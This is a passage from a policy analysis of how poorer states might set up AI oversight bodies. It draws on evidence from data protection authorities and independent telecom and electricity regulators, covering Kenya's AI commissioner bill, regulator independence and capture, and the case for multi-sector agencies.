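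Writing a policy first could settle how the commissioner and existing regulators divide the work before a new body is set up. Latif points out that the communications authority, the central bank, and the insurance and capital markets regulators already govern AI in their own fields to some degree. The bill would let the commissioner delegate powers to any of them, but it sets out no procedure for resolving disagreements, and none of the financial regulators sits on the advisory committee. However, Kenya already launched a national AI strategy in March 2025, and the committee's approach of waiting for a policy has no obvious end date. South Africa also chose to write its policy first and is still redrafting it.

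### India's telecom regulator wanted a new authority

In July 2023, India's telecom regulator recommended creating an independent statutory body called the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India. The government had asked it about AI in telecoms, but it reasoned that the risks of AI spanned sectors and needed one framework.

India's government chose instead to rely on existing laws and leave enforcement to existing regulators, judging that the country did not need a separate AI law at that stage. It set out this approach in its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, which covers a parliamentary committee's March 2026 study of AI. A governance group drawn from the ministries coordinates policy, an expert committee advises it, and an AI Safety Institute tests systems and does research.

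India's reliance on existing regulators for AI is weaker evidence against a new body than it looks. India can leave AI in finance to its strong central bank and securities regulator, an option that states without such regulators lack. It has also been slow to establish the one new digital regulator it decided to create. Parliament provided for a Data Protection Board in August 2023, but the government did not issue the rules to set it up until November 2025, and most of the duties the board is meant to enforce do not begin until May 2027.

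### Spain and El Salvador

Few countries have created an AI supervisor, so there is little record to judge. Spain is an early example. Its government approved the statute of the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence in August 2023, and the agency began work in mid-2024. Its most visible early work was a set of sixteen guides to complying with the EU's AI Act, published in late 2025, which drew on a sandbox where firms tried out the rules on their own high-risk systems. Spain had money, a large civil service and the EU's law to apply, yet the guides came more than two years after the statute.

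El Salvador is a closer match for a thin-capacity state. In early 2025 its legislature created a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, but it did so through a law to promote AI. A new agency's lack of older duties does not help if its new duty is to attract investment. In December 2025 the government agreed with the American company xAI to bring its chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools. A parent who thought the chatbot was teaching a child nonsense would need an agency that could tell the government to stop, and an agency founded to promote AI is poorly placed to do so.

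### How long a new authority takes

Data protection authorities are the best recent test of new regulators in poorer states. Like an AI body, they work across sectors, are unpopular with ministries and are short of specialists, and dozens of countries have set them up within twenty years. Of the 44 African countries that had a data protection law in April 2026, by CIPIT's count, at least seven had no working authority. Some of those seven or more countries may have passed their laws only a year or two earlier. But some of the 37 working authorities are telecom regulators that took on the job, so fewer than 37 new bodies have opened.

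Even in countries that opened an office, the wait for its first fine is long because authorities usually send warnings before they fine anyone. But the first fine has a clear date and shows that the office can finish a case.

| Country | Law | First head in office | First fine | From law to first fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | November 2019 | November 2020 | December 2022 | 3 years 1 month |
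| Brazil | August 2018 | November 2020 | July 2023 | 4 years 11 months |
| South Africa | November 2013 | December 2016 | July 2023 | 9 years 8 months |
| Lesotho | 2011 | None by 2024 | None by 2024 | More than 12 years |

Lesotho's 2011 Data Protection Act provided for a Data Protection Commission, but thirteen years later the government had still not set it up, so no office could enforce people's rights over their data. Money is probably not the whole explanation. Trinidad and Tobago, which is much richer, passed a data protection law the same year and had brought only parts of it into force a decade later. Angola also passed its law in 2011 and had no working agency until 2019.

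Parliaments chose some of the delay. South Africa brought most of its Act into force only in 2020 and gave organisations another year to comply, and Brazil postponed fines until August 2021. Counted from when the authority had both a head and the power to fine, the delay was similar in all three countries: 25 months in Kenya, 23 in Brazil and 24 in South Africa. Three cases are a small sample, and all three countries have more lawyers and money than most low-income states. But two years seems a sensible minimum for a new office to hire investigators, write procedures, and take a case from complaint to penalty. The rest of the delay depends on how fast the government appoints a head, which a determined government can do in a few months.

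An existing agency would not clearly begin enforcement faster than a new body. Zimbabwe's telecom regulator took four and a half years to begin mandatory data protection inspections, while Kenya's new data protection office issued its first fine in about three. The comparison is rough, because Kenya is richer and Zimbabwe's regulator cannot impose administrative fines. Still, it weakens the usual claim that a new body means years of delay that an existing agency would avoid. An existing agency can certainly start work sooner, but whether it decides cases sooner depends on its powers and on how much its managers care about the new work.

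South Africa's Information Regulator imposed its first fine on the justice department, which had let its security software licences lapse before a cyberattack. The fine is also encouraging because it suggests that an office without a ministry to run or operators to please may find it easier to penalise the state, although one case is weak evidence.

### The refused loan in Nairobi

If Kenya had passed the bill and a commissioner had taken office, the trader could complain directly to the commissioner, who would first have to decide whether the system that refused her was high-risk. The bill's strictest duties, including making decisions explainable, apply only to high-risk systems. Finance is on the bill's list of high-risk sectors, but Latif warns that a particular credit-scoring system might fall outside the category, depending on regulations the minister had yet to write. A separate clause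 gives people an explanation and a human review when an automated decision has significant legal effects, but the lender might argue that refusing a small loan has none.

If the system did count as high-risk, the commissioner, like Malawi's regulator, could begin by asking for the assessments the lender should have made before launching the app. Launching without a risk assessment would be an offence.

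iAfrica reports that the AI commissioner could make companies change their algorithms, which a data protection authority or a telecom regulator would struggle to do. This power would be the main benefit of a new body. For example, the commissioner could order a lender to stop using its model on market traders until it had tested the model on a sample of them, or to stop counting a gap in airtime purchases as a sign of risk when a customer may have a second SIM card.

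The order would bind only the lender. Ngugi (2026) likewise notes in *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner* that an algorithm's refusal of a Kenyan's loan is within Kenya's jurisdiction, but foreign model makers do not answer to Kenyan regulators. If the public register showed that five Kenyan lenders rented the same model, the commissioner could test it once and order all five to correct it. The provider could ignore a request from one small lender, but it would be less likely to ignore five customers who all had to change the model or drop it. A central bank could do this for lenders, but the AI commissioner could also see whether landlords or employers used the same score.

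The trader would still have to go to a second office for compensation. Latif points out that the bill creates duties but gives injured people no right to sue for damages. Kenya's data protection law does provide for compensation, so she would take that claim to the data protection commissioner, and only the central bank could act against the lender's licence. A bill meant to give people a single place to complain should let the AI commissioner award compensation, or at least pass her file to the office that can.

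A new AI commissioner would also take time to start enforcing the law. If Parliament had passed the bill in December 2026 and the new office had moved as fast as Kenya's data protection commissioner did, the AI commissioner would have taken office around December 2027 and issued a first fine around January 2030. The bill's short recruitment deadlines don't guarantee a faster start, since the data protection law set much the same ones and the post took a year to fill. The delegation clause would not help before the appointment, because only the commissioner can delegate.

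Parliament could avoid most of the wait with a transitional clause that gives the data protection commissioner the AI powers from the first day and transfers them, with the files and any specialist staff, to the AI commissioner once one takes office. South Africa's Human Rights Commission similarly oversaw the access-to-information law for two decades, until the Information Regulator took over in 2021. A government with a working stopgap may never appoint the AI commissioner, but the trader would still have an office to complain to, which people in Lesotho did not have.

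## Whether a regulator can stay independent of ministers and industry

The office that takes the trader's complaint must also be willing to rule against the lender that refused her, even if that lender belongs to a minister's brother or is the state's own development bank. Utility reformers created separate agencies to keep ministers out of such decisions, and the later history of those agencies is the best evidence on whether legal independence lasts.

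### Why a statute may not protect the agency

Trillas and Staffiero (2007), in *Regulatory Reform, Development and Distributive Concerns*, describe the investor's problem as a game with two moves. A company first decides whether to build a power station. If it builds, the government decides whether to let it charge a fair price or nothing. At a fair price, the company makes a small profit and the public gains just under 1. At a price of zero, the company loses 1 and the public gains 2. Once the station is built, an official who cares only about consumers will choose zero. The company expects this and doesn't build, so both the company and the public get zero.

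Governments try to make their promises to a company credible by giving the decision to a regulator who cares more about the company's return than they do, much as they leave interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. Trillas and Staffiero point out that the government must then keep a promise to leave the regulator alone, which it has the same reasons to break.

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, asked when governments keep their regulatory promises. They compared the phone industries of Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and found that many procedures could work, provided that something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. That restraint has to come from outside the agency. Presidents who control the legislature can have the agency's statute amended, and where judges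 defer to ministries, presidents can ignore it. Levy and Spiller thought that in some countries no regulator could reassure private investors, leaving public ownership as the only feasible choice.

Two years earlier, Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* had suggested a way round weak courts. Judges who rarely overrule a ministry may still have a long tradition of enforcing contracts. If the government writes the rules into the company's licence, it cannot change them without the company's agreement, and the company can sue on the licence like any other contract. Jamaica did this when it privatised its phone company. The licence guaranteed a very high return and a long monopoly, and Spiller warned that a later government might want to renegotiate it, as one did in 1999. Argentina sold its phone network without a proper regulatory structure and left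 the government wide discretion, and only three outside investors were keen to buy.

Mexico shows how much a regulator's independence depends on the legislature. Constitutional reforms in 2013 and 2014 gave autonomy to its telecom regulator and its data protection authority, so abolishing either required a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress. No government could secure that majority for a decade, but the ruling coalition did in 2024 and abolished both bodies that December. A ministry took over data protection a few months later. Few regulators in poorer states have ever had such strong protection.

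### What happened to phone lines and power stations

Researchers have mostly tested independence by checking whether countries gained phone lines or generating capacity after they set up a regulator. Wallsten's *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (1999; revised journal version 2001) covers 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997, including Malawi, Uganda and Kenya. It uses fixed effects, which compare each country with its own past and so remove lasting differences between countries such as Chile and Malawi.

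Privatising the phone company without a separate regulator was associated with 1.45 fewer main lines per 100 people, a large drop relative to the average of 4.45. A separate regulator offset 1.24 of that drop, but made no measurable difference without privatisation. Competition did better than either, with each mobile operator not owned by the old phone company associated with another 0.25 lines per 100 people.

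The results for payphones are more striking. Privatisation without a separate regulator was associated with about 220 fewer payphones per million people, and privatisation with one was associated with almost 650 more. Payphones are also the closest measure of public protection, because people who could not afford a line at home relied on them.

Wallsten measured regulation by whether a country had a telecom agency that was not directly under a ministry. *Regulatory Governance in the Latin American Telecommunications Sector* (Gutiérrez 2002) uses a finer measure, an index that scores each country on its regulator's autonomy, accountability, clarity of role and openness, and on the type of legal act that created it. The regional average rose from 0.29 in the late 1980s to 0.75 in 1996–97. *The Effect of Endogenous Regulation on Telecommunications Expansion and Efficiency* (Gutiérrez 2003) covers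 22 Latin American countries from 1980 to 1997 and reports that better scores were associated with larger and more efficient networks, even after controlling for each network's past performance. Index scores have no natural unit, so this is better evidence of the direction of the relationship than of its size.

Studies of electricity support the same conclusion. *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity* (Cubbin and Stern, 2006) covered 28 developing economies from 1980 to 2001, also with fixed effects. Countries with a regulatory law and a better-governed regulator had more generating capacity per person, after allowing for privatisation and competition. An earlier version (2005) found that the benefit kept growing for at least three years, and probably for more than ten, as the regulator gained experience and a reputation. *Regulatory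 Governance and Sector Performance* (Andrés, Guasch and López Azumendi, 2008) used data on some 250 electricity companies in Latin America and the Caribbean. Both private and public companies performed better where a regulator existed, and the gain again grew with the regulator's experience.

The finding on public companies matters for AI because many of the systems an overseer would inspect belong to the state. It conflicts with Wallsten, who found that a separate regulator made a difference only alongside privatisation. The two studies measured different things in different industries, and Latin American regulators of the 2000s had existed for longer than most of the agencies in Wallsten's data. Either the regulators' experience or the wider institutions around them could explain the different findings.

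### Why countries with regulators may differ anyway

Governments do not create regulators at random. Wallsten's estimates treated reform as unrelated to the state of the phone network, an assumption Wallsten conceded was almost certainly wrong. In those estimates, passing a reform law was associated with about one fewer phone line per 100 people, which Wallsten attributed to bad service driving governments to reform.

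Fixed effects remove lasting differences between countries, but not the effects of other changes made at the same time as the one being studied. Suppose a new government that wants foreign investment sets up a telecom regulator, stabilizes the currency and lets companies take their profits abroad, all in one year. The number of phone lines then grows quickly, and the regression's estimate of the regulator's effect includes growth that the other two measures may have caused.

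Later researchers tried to correct for this. Gutiérrez treated regulation as partly a product of a country's circumstances, and Trillas and Staffiero report that the result survived. Cubbin and Stern tested for reverse influence and found no sign that it mattered. Such corrections usually need a factor that affects whether a country creates a regulator but does not otherwise affect its phone lines or power stations. These factors are hard to find, so the checks are reassuring but not conclusive.

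The reason for creating an agency also matters. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, explains the spread of independent regulators in Europe partly by domestic motives, such as reassuring investors or limiting what the next government can do, and partly by pressure from above and the example of other countries. If a government created the agency because a foreign lender insisted, any improvement is easier to credit to the agency rather than to the government's own zeal. But such a government may also have little interest in obeying the agency.

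The checks on government that Levy and Spiller described may produce both the regulator and the good results credited to it. *Rethinking Power Sector Reform in the Developing World*, a World Bank review that drew on interviews with 20 or more people in each of 15 countries, found that reform was likelier to progress where power was decentralised and open to contest. Trillas and Staffiero describe work by Henisz and Zelner, who scored countries from 1960 to 1994 on how many independent bodies could veto a change of policy. Countries with more such bodies had larger phone networks, though hardly any of them had a separate regulator for most of that period.

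The evidence therefore fits two explanations, and both are probably true. Regulators may help, and they may also be more common in states where ministers already faced limits. Kessides leans towards the second explanation, attributing differences in infrastructure performance to wider institutions that take decades to build. A government with a subservient parliament and timid courts should not expect to match the average results in Latin America by copying a statute from the region.

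### Independence in law and in practice

The studies that Trillas and Staffiero surveyed in 2007 were based on coded statutes, and none had data on how governments treated their regulators. Trillas and Staffiero proposed counting the agency heads who lose their posts before their terms end.

Measuring regulators' independence by what statutes say probably makes it look less useful than it is. Suppose regulators that are independent in practice add 2 phone lines per 100 people, but half of those that are independent by statute take orders from the minister anyway and add none. A researcher who counts all of them as independent will find an average benefit of 1 line per 100 people. Asking the agencies is little better, because regulators may have reasons to report that they are independent when they are not, as Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda note.

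Cubbin and Stern drew on the longer record of central banks. Among rich countries, those with more legally independent central banks tend to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence explains little about inflation, and how often governments replace the governor predicts it better. One later study found that this result depended on including countries with very high inflation, and that legal protection did seem to matter without them. So the law matters somewhat in calmer economies, but a statute alone is not enough to judge whether a regulator in a poorer state is independent.

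Turnover is simple to calculate. An agency with five heads in ten years has a turnover of 0.5 a year, so its average head lasted two years of what may have been a five-year term. Trillas and Montoya later gathered this kind of evidence for telecom regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean and compared it with what the law provided. A head who never annoys the minister will serve a full term, so low turnover can mean independence or obedience. Turnover is more informative alongside a list of the agency's decisions against the government.

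The World Bank's review covers the situation closest to that of an agency overseeing a ministry's use of AI. About 13 percent of developing countries created an electricity regulator while one state company still ran the whole industry. When the regulator and the company both report to the same ministry, the regulator has trouble exercising authority. The designers of the reforms expected an agency with its own income and leadership to keep politics out of electricity prices, but the review concludes that this proved impossible.

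### Shutdown orders in Uganda

The Uganda Communications Commission has most of the strengths that lead people to favor a telecom regulator for overseeing AI. It has engineers, a levy on operators' revenue and the power to license every phone company. The Uganda Communications Act of 2013 requires it to act independently but also to follow the minister's written policy guidelines, and the minister appoints its board with the Cabinet's approval.

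On election day in February 2016, the commission ordered operators to block social media and mobile money. President Yoweri Museveni defended the block as a temporary security measure. Two days before the January 2021 election, the commission ordered a block on social media, and the next evening it had operators cut the internet entirely for nearly five days. Museveni, speaking on television, linked the social media block to Facebook's removal of accounts that supported his party. In January 2026 the commission ordered another shutdown two days before the vote, after officials had denied planning one.

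Wallsten's yes-or-no measure classifies the commission as a separate regulator. Its levy did not protect it, and its licensing power made it more useful to the government, because operators that ignored an order would have risked their licences. The same power would let a telecom regulator attach AI rules to an operator's licence. In a crisis, ministers have more reason to control an agency that can switch off a network than one that only handles complaints.

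Uganda's police have bought a national network of Huawei cameras that can recognise faces. An AI overseer ought to check how often the system picks out the wrong person and whether officers use it to find people who attended a rally. A commission that cuts off the internet during an election is very unlikely to order the police to stop using the cameras.

In Zimbabwe, by contrast, a court restrained the executive when the telecom regulator had not. In January 2019 the minister for national security ordered operators to shut down the internet, without going through the regulator. Within a week a High Court judge ruled that the minister had no power to issue the order. The judge decided only who could issue it, leaving open whether a government may shut down the internet. Few investors would call Zimbabwe's courts strong, but Levy and Spiller's condition requires only that officials sometimes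 lose in court.

### Bribes in Uzbekistan and influence in Mexico

Uzbekistan is a well-documented case of phone companies buying a regulator's decisions. According to US prosecutors, three foreign operators seeking licences and frequencies there in the 2000s, VimpelCom, Telia and MTS, paid more than $865 million in bribes to Gulnara Karimova, daughter of the then president, who had influence over the telecom regulator. Between 2016 and 2019, the companies admitted to the scheme and agreed to penalties totalling about $2.6 billion. Prosecutors charged Karimova in 2019.

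The companies had little need to bribe the regulator's staff because they could pay someone the staff obeyed. Political capture had made industry capture easier. Laffont's remedy, rewarding regulators more for honesty than a bribe would, would not have helped, since the money went to a person who could overrule them. A government that raises its inspectors' salaries to prevent corruption should also ask who can informally pressure the head of the agency.

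The punishment came from abroad, mainly because the companies had shares or bonds in the United States. The same US foreign bribery law could apply to a foreign AI provider with American investors if it bribed an inspector. But a thinly staffed state cannot rely on US enforcement, because the US government halted new cases under that law for several months in 2025.

Firms can also use the courts to hold off a regulator. In Mexico, the phone companies controlled by Carlos Slim were known for winning court orders that suspended the regulator's decisions. Faccio and Zingales cite a 2012 OECD study that found insufficient competition in the industry. A new autonomous regulator then imposed special rules on Slim's company. His estimated wealth fell from $79.6 billion in 2014 to $47.1 billion in 2016, in part because investors sold the company's shares after the new rules. The regulator's independence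 had made a difference to a very powerful firm, but Congress abolished the agency in 2024.

An industry can influence its regulator without bribes or lawsuits if the regulator has to hire from that industry. Trillas and Staffiero observe that new utility regulators often take many of their staff from the old monopoly. This was partly intended, because such staff understand the industry's need for a return on investment. An AI overseer would have to recruit from banks, phone companies and the local offices of foreign software firms, and those employers could hire its best people back.

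### How ministers and firms could press each host

| Host | Pressure from ministers | Pressure from firms |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom or multi-utility regulator | Appoint its board; approve its budget; call on it in a security crisis | A few large operators supply most of its income |
| Data protection authority | Leave posts empty; keep its budget small; exempt the police | Most firms are too small to matter; banks and platforms can outspend it |
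| Sector ministry or regulator | Give direct orders inside a ministry; a central bank is better protected | Staff deal with one industry every day and may later work in it |
| New AI body | Delay the first appointment; write its regulations; abolish it early | Providers offer free training and scarce experts |

Suppose the state's development bank owns the trader's lender, and the finance minister has promised a million small loans before the next election. The minister would not want a regulator to announce that the scoring model rejects market women.

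A minister would struggle to cut the telecom regulator's funding if the agency can spend its own levy without permission. To get an AI complaint dropped, the minister would probably work through the board, or remind the agency's head that the next spectrum auction needs the finance ministry's support. The agency could easily give way, because the complaint has nothing to do with telecoms and dropping it would upset none of the operators.

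The data protection authority's investigation of a complaint could stall if the commissioner's term ends and the government is slow to name a successor, because staff may have nobody with the power to sign an order. But handling such complaints is part of the authority's main work, so dropping one would be harder to explain.

A central bank has the best chance of refusing a minister's demands. Governors often have fixed terms and legal protection, and the International Monetary Fund and foreign lenders notice when a government dismisses one. The bank could still choose not to take an AI case, since its main concern is bad loans. Few other sector bodies have similar protection. An education ministry that chose a program to allocate school places, for example, is not independent of its minister.

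A new AI body would face the most varied pressure. Kenya's bill, for example, would let the minister who promotes the digital industry recommend the commissioner's dismissal. A new body would also start with a budget but few defenders. Users, lawyers and journalists will object when a minister attacks a regulator that has won people refunds or stopped a bad system, but building that record takes some years.

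Firms are a smaller threat to the regulator's independence than ministers in this example, but that would change if the lender were a large private bank. A host agency that covers many industries may depend less on any one of them than a central bank, which deals with the same few banks all year.

### How far the utility evidence applies to AI

Independent utility regulators exist largely to protect firms from the state. In Trillas and Staffiero's game-theoretic model, the ideal regulator gives a company's profits more weight than the government would. An AI overseer with that preference would be captured by industry. Researchers have found that separate regulators were associated with more phone lines and power stations, probably because independence reassured investors. This doesn't show that independence would improve AI oversight, because a country could also reassure AI investors by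 never inspecting anything.

Weak regulation can even increase investment. Alleman and Rappoport (2015), in *Regulation of Latin American's Information & Communications Technology (ICT) Sector*, found suggestive evidence that looser regulation raised telecom investment by allowing higher prices. Telefónica, a phone company with a clear interest in that conclusion, paid for the work, but the mechanism is plausible because companies can use the extra revenue to build new towers.

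A few studies measured outcomes closer to protecting people, including Wallsten's on payphones. Estache and colleagues looked at affordability, quality and efficiency in telecoms between 1990 and 2003. According to Trillas and Staffiero, the study found that independent regulators were associated with more affordable service and more productive companies, but worse quality. An AI overseer's work is mostly about quality, such as whether the tuberculosis program misses cases or the credit model turns away good borrowers. The one study here that measured quality is therefore mildly discouraging, although a phone network that expands quickly to poorer customers may well have more faults for a while.

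The penalty for breaking the promise is also different. If a minister overrules the telecom regulator, the next investor will ask for a higher return or stay away. But no investor withdraws when a minister stops an inspector from testing welfare software. The firm that sold the software may welcome the decision, and the people who lose their benefits cannot turn to another state for them.

Governments face something like investor pressure to keep data protection authorities independent. The European Union lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, and one test is whether they have a functioning, independent authority. Outsourcing firms want that status, which gives a finance minister a reason to leave the authority alone. The test has not been very strict. Argentina has had the status since 2003, even though its authority sat inside the justice ministry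 until 2017. Still, governments face no comparable foreign pressure to keep a new AI body or a telecom regulator independent.

The gap between law and practice carries over to AI, because a minister can leave a post vacant in any field. So does the finding that the benefits of electricity regulators grew slowly, which suggests that a government should not give up on an AI overseer after two years with few results. The most relevant finding is that regulators had trouble with state-owned utilities, since ministries and the police are among the main users of AI in many poorer states. An overseer that reports to the ICT ministry should not be the only body that can check that ministry's systems.

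The order of reform probably matters too. *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries* (2004), a study of 25 countries from 1985 to 2001, found that generation and capacity were higher where an independent regulator was set up before privatisation. According to the World Bank's review, 52 percent of developing countries let private companies into electricity before they had a regulator, and 34 percent did the reverse. Nearly every country has let AI systems in before setting up a regulator for them. By the time one opens, ministries will have signed software contracts, some of which will forbid outside testing. A finance ministry could deal with this now, without any AI law, by refusing to pay for a system unless the contract allows inspection.

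Spiller's advice about licences also applies to AI, with one change. Where courts are weak on administrative law, a vague duty to ensure that AI is fair lets a minister pressure the agency and leaves a judge little to enforce. But any magistrate can check compliance with a duty to give every refused applicant a written reason within thirty days. In telecoms the company could sue on its licence, but for AI the person refused would need the right to sue, so that the rule still works when the regulator has given in to pressure. The drawback is rigidity, as it was in Jamaica. Parliament would have to choose duties that will still make sense after the technology changes, as the right to a reason and a human review probably will.

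A statute can also make publication automatic. If the law requires the overseer to publish every inspection report within sixty days unless a court forbids it, a minister who wants to suppress the finding about market women has to persuade a judge in open court. A private call to the agency's head would not be enough, because she would have to break the law to comply.

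## Whether one agency can stretch scarce staff across several fields

A country with three qualified AI inspectors could put all three in one office, or give one each to the telecom regulator, the health ministry and the central bank. Governments that were selling their phone, power and water companies in the 1990s faced a similar choice between creating one regulator and creating several.

### The argument for a single utility regulator

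Warrick Smith made the best-known case for one regulator for several utilities in the World Bank's *Utility Regulators* (1997). He argued that the work is much the same in every utility: applying the pricing rules, letting competitors into a monopoly's market, and dealing with companies and customers. An economist who has learned to check a power company's costs can therefore check a water company's. Smith advised governments to avoid multiplying agencies, because each new one scatters expertise and creates coordination work. He allowed an exception where one agency's duties would conflict, as when it must both promote investment in an industry and judge that industry's disputes.

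Three years later, in a World Bank paper on telecom law, Schwarz and Satola (2000) listed the advantages and disadvantages of a multi-sector regulator. Many of the disadvantages are the reverse of the advantages. The table pairs the main gains with their risks and illustrates each pair with an agency that regulates phones and electricity and then takes on AI.

| Expected gain | Matching risk | Illustration |
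|---|---|---|
| One set of lawyers and economists serves every field | Expertise in each field gets thinner | A lawyer can draft orders against phone companies and hospitals; a radio engineer cannot judge an X-ray program |
| Staff move to whichever field is busiest | The busiest field keeps them | The AI inspector helps with an electricity price review and never comes back |
| A ruling in one field tells firms in others what to expect | The agency applies a rule where it does not fit | Thirty days to give a reason suits a refused loan but not a missed tuberculosis case |
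| The agency depends less on any one ministry or industry | Whoever captures it captures every field at once | A minister who controls it over internet shutdowns also controls the inspection of police cameras |
| One strong agency is less likely to fail | If it fails, it fails everywhere | A bribery scandal over spectrum stops work on AI complaints |

Smith argued that separate agencies spread the risk of failure but are weaker. For example, suppose one well-staffed agency has a 20 percent chance of failing, and three small ones each have a 40 percent chance, independent of one another. The single agency would leave all three fields without a regulator 20 percent of the time, while the three small agencies would all fail only about 6 percent of the time. But the small agencies would leave an average of 1.2 fields uncovered, against 0.6 for the single agency.

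Smith's argument about political capture does not apply well to AI. He expected a minister's interference in water prices to alarm power and phone companies too, because they would fear the same treatment. Phone companies have no such reason to care whether a minister interferes with an AI inspector.

Thin expertise is the more serious risk. Smith's answer was to give each industry its own department under a shared commission, and US states have long organised their utility commissions this way. *The Next Step for Telecom Regulation*, by Henten, Samarajiva and Melody, reports that most staff in these commissions specialise in one sector and work in separate divisions. Only the commissioners, senior managers and lawyers who run hearings work across all sectors, though the divisions also share buildings, libraries and training rooms. The paper found little evidence of savings on regulation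 itself, except among the commissioners, and noted that separate agencies could share a building without merging. An AI unit inside such a commission could therefore expect to borrow a lawyer and a hearing room, but it would still have to find its own inspectors.

Relying on generalists can also be expensive. *Considerations for the Design and Transformation of Regulatory Systems* (Castaneda, Jamison and Phillips, 2014) describes how companies often out-negotiated the politicians who regulated utilities directly. In at least one case, the agreed prices were so profitable that the company was embarrassed and charged less than the politicians had allowed. An agency that negotiates with an AI provider without anyone who understands the product could make a similar mistake, and few AI companies are likely to correct it voluntarily.

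### Why two regulators may be harder to bribe

In Laffont's model of regulation, a firm will pay a regulator up to the extra profit it makes from keeping a secret, and the government must offer a reward proportional to that profit to keep the regulator honest. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that the government can sometimes pay less if it splits the work between two regulators.

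Suppose a lender hides from the government that its model marks women down and that it charges some borrowers a secret fee. The lender makes 10 in extra profit if the government learns neither fact, 4 if the government learns one, and nothing if the government learns both. A single inspector who knows both facts can sell her silence for up to 10.

Now suppose two inspectors in separate agencies each know one secret. If the second inspector keeps quiet, the first one's silence is worth 6 to the lender, who keeps 10 instead of 4. If the second reports, the first one's silence is worth only 4, because the lender keeps 4 instead of nothing. The first inspector does not know which will happen, so 4 is the most she can demand and be sure the lender will pay. The same is true of the second. The bribes now total 8 instead of 10, so if *k* is one half, the government can keep both inspectors honest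 with rewards totaling 4 instead of 5.

The saving disappears if each secret is worth 5 whatever happens to the other. It also disappears if the inspectors share information, because together they can demand the full 10. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, call this second problem the major weakness of the argument. It seems especially serious in a small capital city, where a country's few specialists probably trained together and have worked in the same offices.

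Poor countries have more to gain from separating regulatory powers, since public money is scarce and firms can hide more from the state. But Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, found that the conditions that make separation valuable also make it more expensive to put in place. Aubert and Laffont suggest that a country begin with centralised regulation and simple rules while it trains its people, then separate some of the work as regulation becomes more sophisticated. That is sensible advice for AI, provided the first agency does not become powerful enough to prevent the split.

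Aubert and Laffont also discuss a model of honest officials who make mistakes, which the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed. Suppose officials wrongly approve 30 percent of bad AI systems and wrongly reject 30 percent of good ones. The results depend on how many offices have to approve a system:

| Rule | Bad systems approved | Good systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| One office decides | 30% | 70% |
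| Two offices must both approve | 9% | 49% |
| Approval from either of two offices is enough | 51% | 91% |

Requiring both offices to agree is worthwhile when bad systems are common and a mistake does great harm. A government might require it for face recognition in police cameras. For crop-advice programs, the same rule would keep out too many useful products and take up twice as many inspectors. A state with few staff could get a second office's opinion on perhaps a handful of systems a year.

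### Where sharing helps, and where pay is the problem

Henten and colleagues concluded that the multi-sector model mainly suits countries that do not yet have an effective telecom regulator. They thought countries that do have one would be more interested in extending it to broadcasting and the internet. They argued for this view but did not test it on data. Their reasoning is plausible, because a state without a working regulator must first build one competent, independent office, which is easier than building three.

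The countries that would gain most from a shared agency are those where the agency would still be learning its first job. If a government creates a utility regulator in January and adds AI to its duties in June, the agency's few lawyers will be writing their first electricity licences when the first AI complaints arrive. The government would do better to give the agency the legal power to take on AI from the start, but begin with a small task, such as keeping a register of the AI systems in public offices.

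Schwarz and Satola recommended writing an agency's statute so that the agency can later expand into other fields. A telecom law that requires every board member to have telecom experience makes this harder. They thought merging existing agencies was the worst way to build a shared one, since the staff have reason to resist. Adding AI to an agency's duties avoids a merger, but it can still provoke a dispute if another agency, such as the data protection authority, thinks the work belongs to it.

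Sharing staff across fields does little to raise pay, and low pay may be the main reason an agency is short of staff. Henten and colleagues observed that many regulators collect enough money from operators to hire good people, but civil service rules cap the salaries they can offer. Procurement rules meant to prevent corruption also make it hard to hire consultants unless a donor pays for them. If a regulator can pay a statistician at most $800 a month and a local bank offers her $2,500, she will probably leave, whether the regulator oversees one industry or five.

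Smith (1997), in a companion note on *Utility Regulators*, recommended exempting regulators from civil service pay scales for this reason, and advised them to keep few permanent staff and hire consultants for specialised tasks. A large staff does not guarantee skill. Aubert and Laffont report that Argentina's water regulator had many employees but still had to hire foreign consultants because its own people lacked expertise.

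Argentina also shows that separate regulators can do well or badly in the same country. Its gas and electricity regulators, each with its own statute, performed much better than its telecom and water regulators. All four drew their income from their industries, but the gas and electricity agencies had skilled staff and more autonomy. The telecom regulator, which the government had created by decree, changed ministries twice, and its first board was made up of former officials who had not supported privatisation. Each agency regulated only one industry, so the number of industries does not explain the difference, but four agencies are too few to isolate the cause.

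### Five regulators in West Africa

In the most relevant study of poor countries, from 2008, the consulting firm Hellerstein & Associates and a University of Florida research centre reviewed the literature and compared regulators in five African countries. Cape Verde, The Gambia and Niger had multi-sector regulators, while Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had separate ones for each sector. PPIAF, a donor-funded programme that advises governments on private investment in infrastructure, paid for the work.

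*Are MSRAs a Good Model to use in Developing Countries?*, a summary by Hellerstein, Jorge and colleagues, concludes that multi-sector regulatory agencies (MSRAs) could in theory save money and skilled labour, but that it was too early to judge whether they did in practice. Active work in one sector did not always produce knowledge or action in another. Where staff were few, covering several complex sectors put more demands on qualified people, slowed their learning and could delay decisions.

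Many problems had nothing to do with how many sectors an agency covered. Regulators lacked sector laws, data from the companies and basic tools such as cost models. Many had no strategic plan or had written one only recently, so they reacted to events. According to PPIAF's overview of its work in Senegal, the study found several weaknesses in the country's electricity regulator, which covered a single sector. The comparison covers five countries and has no common measure of results, so it cannot show which model works better, but it suggests that merging agencies will not make up for missing laws and data.

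The five countries have since gone in different directions:

| Country | Arrangement in 2008 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Verde | Multi-sector regulator, ARE | Merged with the communications regulator in 2018 to form ARME |
| The Gambia | Multi-sector regulator, PURA | Still a multi-sector regulator |
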